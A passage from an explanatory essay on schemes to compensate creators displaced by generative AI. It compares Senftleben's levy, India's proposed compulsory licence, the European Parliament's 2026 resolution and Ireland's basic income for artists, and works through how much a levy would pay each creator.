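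In return, developers could train on anything without asking permission or paying in advance. Senftleben thinks this would produce better and less biased models than the EU's current rules, which let rights holders opt out of commercial training. Artists who object to training on principle could no longer opt out.

He offers two legal foundations for the payment:

- **A right of the whole profession.** In 1990 the German scholar Adolf Dietz proposed that publishers who profit from the works of long-dead authors should pay something to living ones. The right to this money would belong to the "community of authors", not to any individual. The German government had included a similar idea in its 1965 copyright bill, but parliament dropped it. Senftleben would extend the right to AI output, which uses ideas and styles that nobody owns.
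- **Delayed payment for training.** AI systems can imitate human art only because developers trained them on it, so the levy could count as compensation for that copying, which developers pay once they start selling the product.

The choice could matter a great deal to an illustrator whose pictures no developer copied. She has the same claim as any other illustrator if the right belongs to the profession. But if the levy compensates for copying, illustrators whose pictures are in the training data could object to sharing it with her, much as the studio musicians did.

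A case before the EU's highest court, C-840/24, raises a similar problem. According to Flechsig, a German copyright lawyer, the court's adviser Maciej Szpunar thinks collecting societies may spend part of their income on cultural activities that also benefit people who hold no rights, as long as the rights holders still receive fair compensation. Flechsig sees no legal basis for this.

Senftleben's levy remains a proposal, and other scholars have made similar ones. Josef Drexl, for example, wants AI companies to pay a levy to the press and creatives, according to heise online's *Legal scholars*. Composers have collecting societies, but none of these societies yet has a way to collect for AI output, according to a document on urheber.info, the website of a German alliance of creators' organisations.

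### India's compulsory licence

The Indian government's industry department published a plan for AI royalties on 8 December 2025. Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) called it probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government to pay for AI training. Developers could train on every copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and the owners could not refuse. Developers would owe royalties once they commercialised their systems (government announcement, copy on TaxTMI). A government-appointed committee would set the rate as a percentage of the developer's global revenue, and a new central body would collect the money and share it among collecting societies, one for each class of work (BananaIP).

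Like Senftleben's levy, this plan charges developers when they earn money instead of when they train. But it pays creators for their works rather than for belonging to a profession. SpicyIP's *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026) points out that only registered works would receive royalties, and that the central body might sort them by market value into high, medium and low categories. Creators with no access to a collecting society could receive nothing.

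An illustrator whose pictures were never in the training data might still receive money if she had registered them and the central body did not check which pictures each developer had used. But the money would go to the copyright owner, so if she had sold her copyrights to the magazine, the magazine would receive it.

Many creators would also dislike having no right to refuse. Spain's government drafted a decree for a similar licence that let creators opt out, but even that decree failed after a severe backlash. SpicyIP cites an informal survey in which Spanish authors said they would rather keep their works out of AI training than be paid for them.

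The Indian plan has stalled. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop using articles from the news agency ANI while their case continues. The judge provisionally found that the training was fair dealing, which would make it lawful without a licence (Thyagarajan, *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*). Parliament could still require royalties, but developers would have a stronger argument against paying them. In October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee had not prepared the second half of its plan, which the government had promised by February.

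### The European Parliament's resolution

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament voted by 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, for a resolution on copyright and generative AI. Parliament's summary, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), says that members considered current copyright law insufficient for licensing works to AI developers. They wanted a better market in licences, and the committee that drafted the resolution had rejected a general licence to train in exchange for a flat fee. This approach is almost the opposite of India's and Senftleben's.

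The resolution would not help an illustrator whose pictures no developer wants, because she would have no one to license them to. It is also not a law. The European Commission welcomed it that July in its reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), but neither document obliges a developer to pay anyone.

### Ireland's basic income for artists

Ireland has gone further than any of these proposals by paying artists, though for reasons that had little to do with AI. After the pandemic closed theatres and concert halls, the government started a pilot scheme in 2022 that paid 2,000 artists and other creative workers €325 a week, or €16,900 a year before tax. More than 8,000 eligible people applied, and the government picked the recipients by lottery. It also followed 1,000 applicants it had not picked.

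Because a lottery decided who got the money, later differences between the groups probably came from the payment. This makes the results more reliable than those of most studies of artists' incomes. A government-commissioned evaluation by the consultancy Alma Economics in 2025 found that each month recipients earned over €500 more from their art and about €280 less from other work, and received about €100 less in welfare payments.

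The evaluation's best-known finding is that every €1 of public money produced €1.39 in benefits to society. The scheme still had a net cost to the government of about €72 million. The consultants arrived at nearly €80 million of the roughly €100 million in benefits by putting a money value on recipients' improved wellbeing. Without that amount, each €1 produced less than 30 cents in benefits. Feeling less anxious is a real benefit, but the estimate depends heavily on the money value assigned to it, and recipients who wanted the scheme to continue had a reason to describe its effects generously.

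In February 2026 the government announced a permanent scheme, again with 2,000 places at €325 a week. Each recipient can receive the money for three years out of every six.

If the magazine were in Dublin, its illustrators could apply to the scheme regardless of what was in the training data, as long as they qualified as practising artists. At the pilot's odds, two or three of the ten would win a place. Each would receive €16,900 a year, far more than AI had cost them, and the other seven or eight would get nothing.

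| Scheme | Could it pay an illustrator whose pictures no developer copied? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American musicians' fund | Yes, in the equivalent case of a musician who had never recorded, if hired for a concert | Still running |
| Senftleben's levy | Yes, through a collecting society or its cultural fund | Academic proposal |
| India's licence | Perhaps, if she owned registered pictures | Stalled |
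| European Parliament's resolution | No | Not binding |
| Ireland's basic income | Yes, if she won a place | Permanent scheme announced |

### How much a levy would pay

The sum each creator receives from a levy depends on four numbers:

payment per creator = spending on AI × levy rate × (1 − share spent on administration) ÷ number of creators

Suppose people and companies in one country spend £1 billion a year on AI systems that can write, draw or compose. The government puts a 5% levy on that spending, which raises £50 million. Administration takes 10% of the levy, the same share that the American musicians' fund set aside for it in 1948. The remaining £45 million, split equally among 100,000 creators, gives each of them £450 a year.

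That is three-quarters of the £600 that the magazine's illustrators lose on average, but it is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Levy rate | Creators who share the money | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100,000 | £450 |
| 5% | 200,000 | £225 |
| 5% | 20,000 | £2,250 |
| 10% | 100,000 | £900 |

The magazine itself would contribute hardly any of this. Its 30 generated pictures earn the developer at most £150 a year, so a 5% levy would raise at most £7.50, or 75p for each of the ten illustrators. Even a levy that took all the developer's earnings from the magazine would raise no more than £150, against the illustrators' £6,000 loss. Generators displace illustrators because they are so cheap, so the money spent on generated pictures could never replace what illustrators used to earn.

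Almost all of the £450 would therefore come from people who have displaced no artist, such as an accountant who uses a chatbot to write emails. Senftleben's test permits this, because it depends on what a system can do, not on what its customers do with it. But in the 2010 Spanish case, the court also ruled that countries may not charge a private-copying levy on equipment clearly meant for other uses, such as discs that a company buys to store its own records. AI companies would probably make a similar argument about their business customers.

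A levy on revenue would also miss free models, because an editor who downloads an image generator and runs it on her own computer pays nobody.

A levy could also protect illustrators by making generated pictures more expensive, and Senftleben suggests that lawmakers could in theory set it high enough to cancel AI's cost advantage. For the magazine, that would take a charge of about £195 on a £5 picture. The editor would go back to commissioning all 50 pictures, so the levy would raise nothing from her. The village theatre that would pay up to £50 for a poster would go without one. A 5% levy would add at most 25p and would not change either decision.

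### Famous artists and weekend trumpeters

Collecting societies often divide money according to how much the public uses each person's work, so a levy could mostly reward people who are already successful. If the top 1% of creators received 30% of the £45 million, they would get £13,500 each and everyone else about £318. India's value categories could also favour successful creators. Geiger, Scalzini and Bossi (2025) write that copyright has served authors and performers poorly since its beginnings, and that revenue is still often distributed unfairly. A society run by publishers as well as authors might also give publishers a share.

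A law could prevent these outcomes by requiring equal payments, capping the largest ones, or letting creators vote on the rules. Senftleben would divide the money among types of work, perhaps according to what users ask AI systems to produce, and put much of it into funds for new projects. A fund could commission picture books for school libraries and reserve half of the jobs for beginners. This would also give some help to the 16-year-old who hopes to become an illustrator, whose loss is a collective harm that payments to established artists cannot repair.

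Equal payments have the opposite problem, as the New York musicians complained. Many people will call themselves illustrators if doing so gets them £450. Any eligibility rule will either pay some people who have lost nothing or exclude some who have lost a lot. For example, the government could pay only those who earned at least half their income from illustration before image generators appeared. That would favour the people most likely to have lost work, including those who have since left the profession, but it would exclude every newcomer.

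### The cost of collecting

Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, thinks collective payment for AI would be very difficult to run because developers use billions of works with a vast number of owners. She expects administration to use up a significant part of the money, and individual artists to receive too little to make much difference. If every country had its own scheme, the combined charges might make generative AI too expensive to develop, particularly for small companies.

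Senftleben answers that her objection assumes a system that tracks each work. His levy would not need to track works, since it would pay whole categories of creators through societies that already send them money. Companies would owe it only in countries where they earn revenue. The American musicians' fund supports his case on cost, since Rosenbaum managed more than 1.35 million payments with a staff of 18. But Rosenbaum had union branches in hundreds of towns to find the musicians and handle the paperwork. Illustrators and copywriters are less organised, so finding them would cost more.

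Samuelson's point about small payments is harder to answer. Under the assumptions above, a creator would get less than £9 a week. An illustrator who had lost £600 might be glad of it, but one who had lost £10,000 would still have to find another job. If the same £45 million went to fewer people in larger payments, as in Ireland, it would give about 2,700 of them Ireland's €16,900 a year, at roughly £1 to €1.

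### Other people who lose work

Like illustrators, call-centre workers, bookkeepers and programmers can lose income when the people who pay them use AI instead, and many of them are less likely than artists to get public sympathy. A levy that pays only creators needs a reason to put them first.

One reason to pay artists in particular is that developers built generators from their work. This distinguishes an illustrator from a bookkeeper, but not from a programmer, whose code developers also used, or from the millions of people whose forum posts helped train chatbots to converse. It also does little to justify paying an illustrator whose pictures no developer copied. Open Future criticises India's plan on similar grounds, because the plan would pay only rights holders for what the group regards as a much wider problem.

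Senftleben also argues that human art has a special value to society because artists can criticise the conditions they live under and imagine better ones. That is a good reason to fund art, and Ireland's scheme has a similar rationale. But it is a weak reason to compensate people for displacement, because it favours a daring novelist who has lost nothing over a copywriter who has lost all her clients.

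A government could instead help everyone who loses work to AI, through unemployment benefits, retraining or a general basic income. Senftleben prefers collecting societies because artists can decide how to spend the money, without depending on politicians who might cut the budget or punish critics. This is a sound reason to keep ministers from choosing which artists to support, but not a reason to pay an illustrator who has lost £600 while paying nothing to a call-centre worker who has lost her whole salary.
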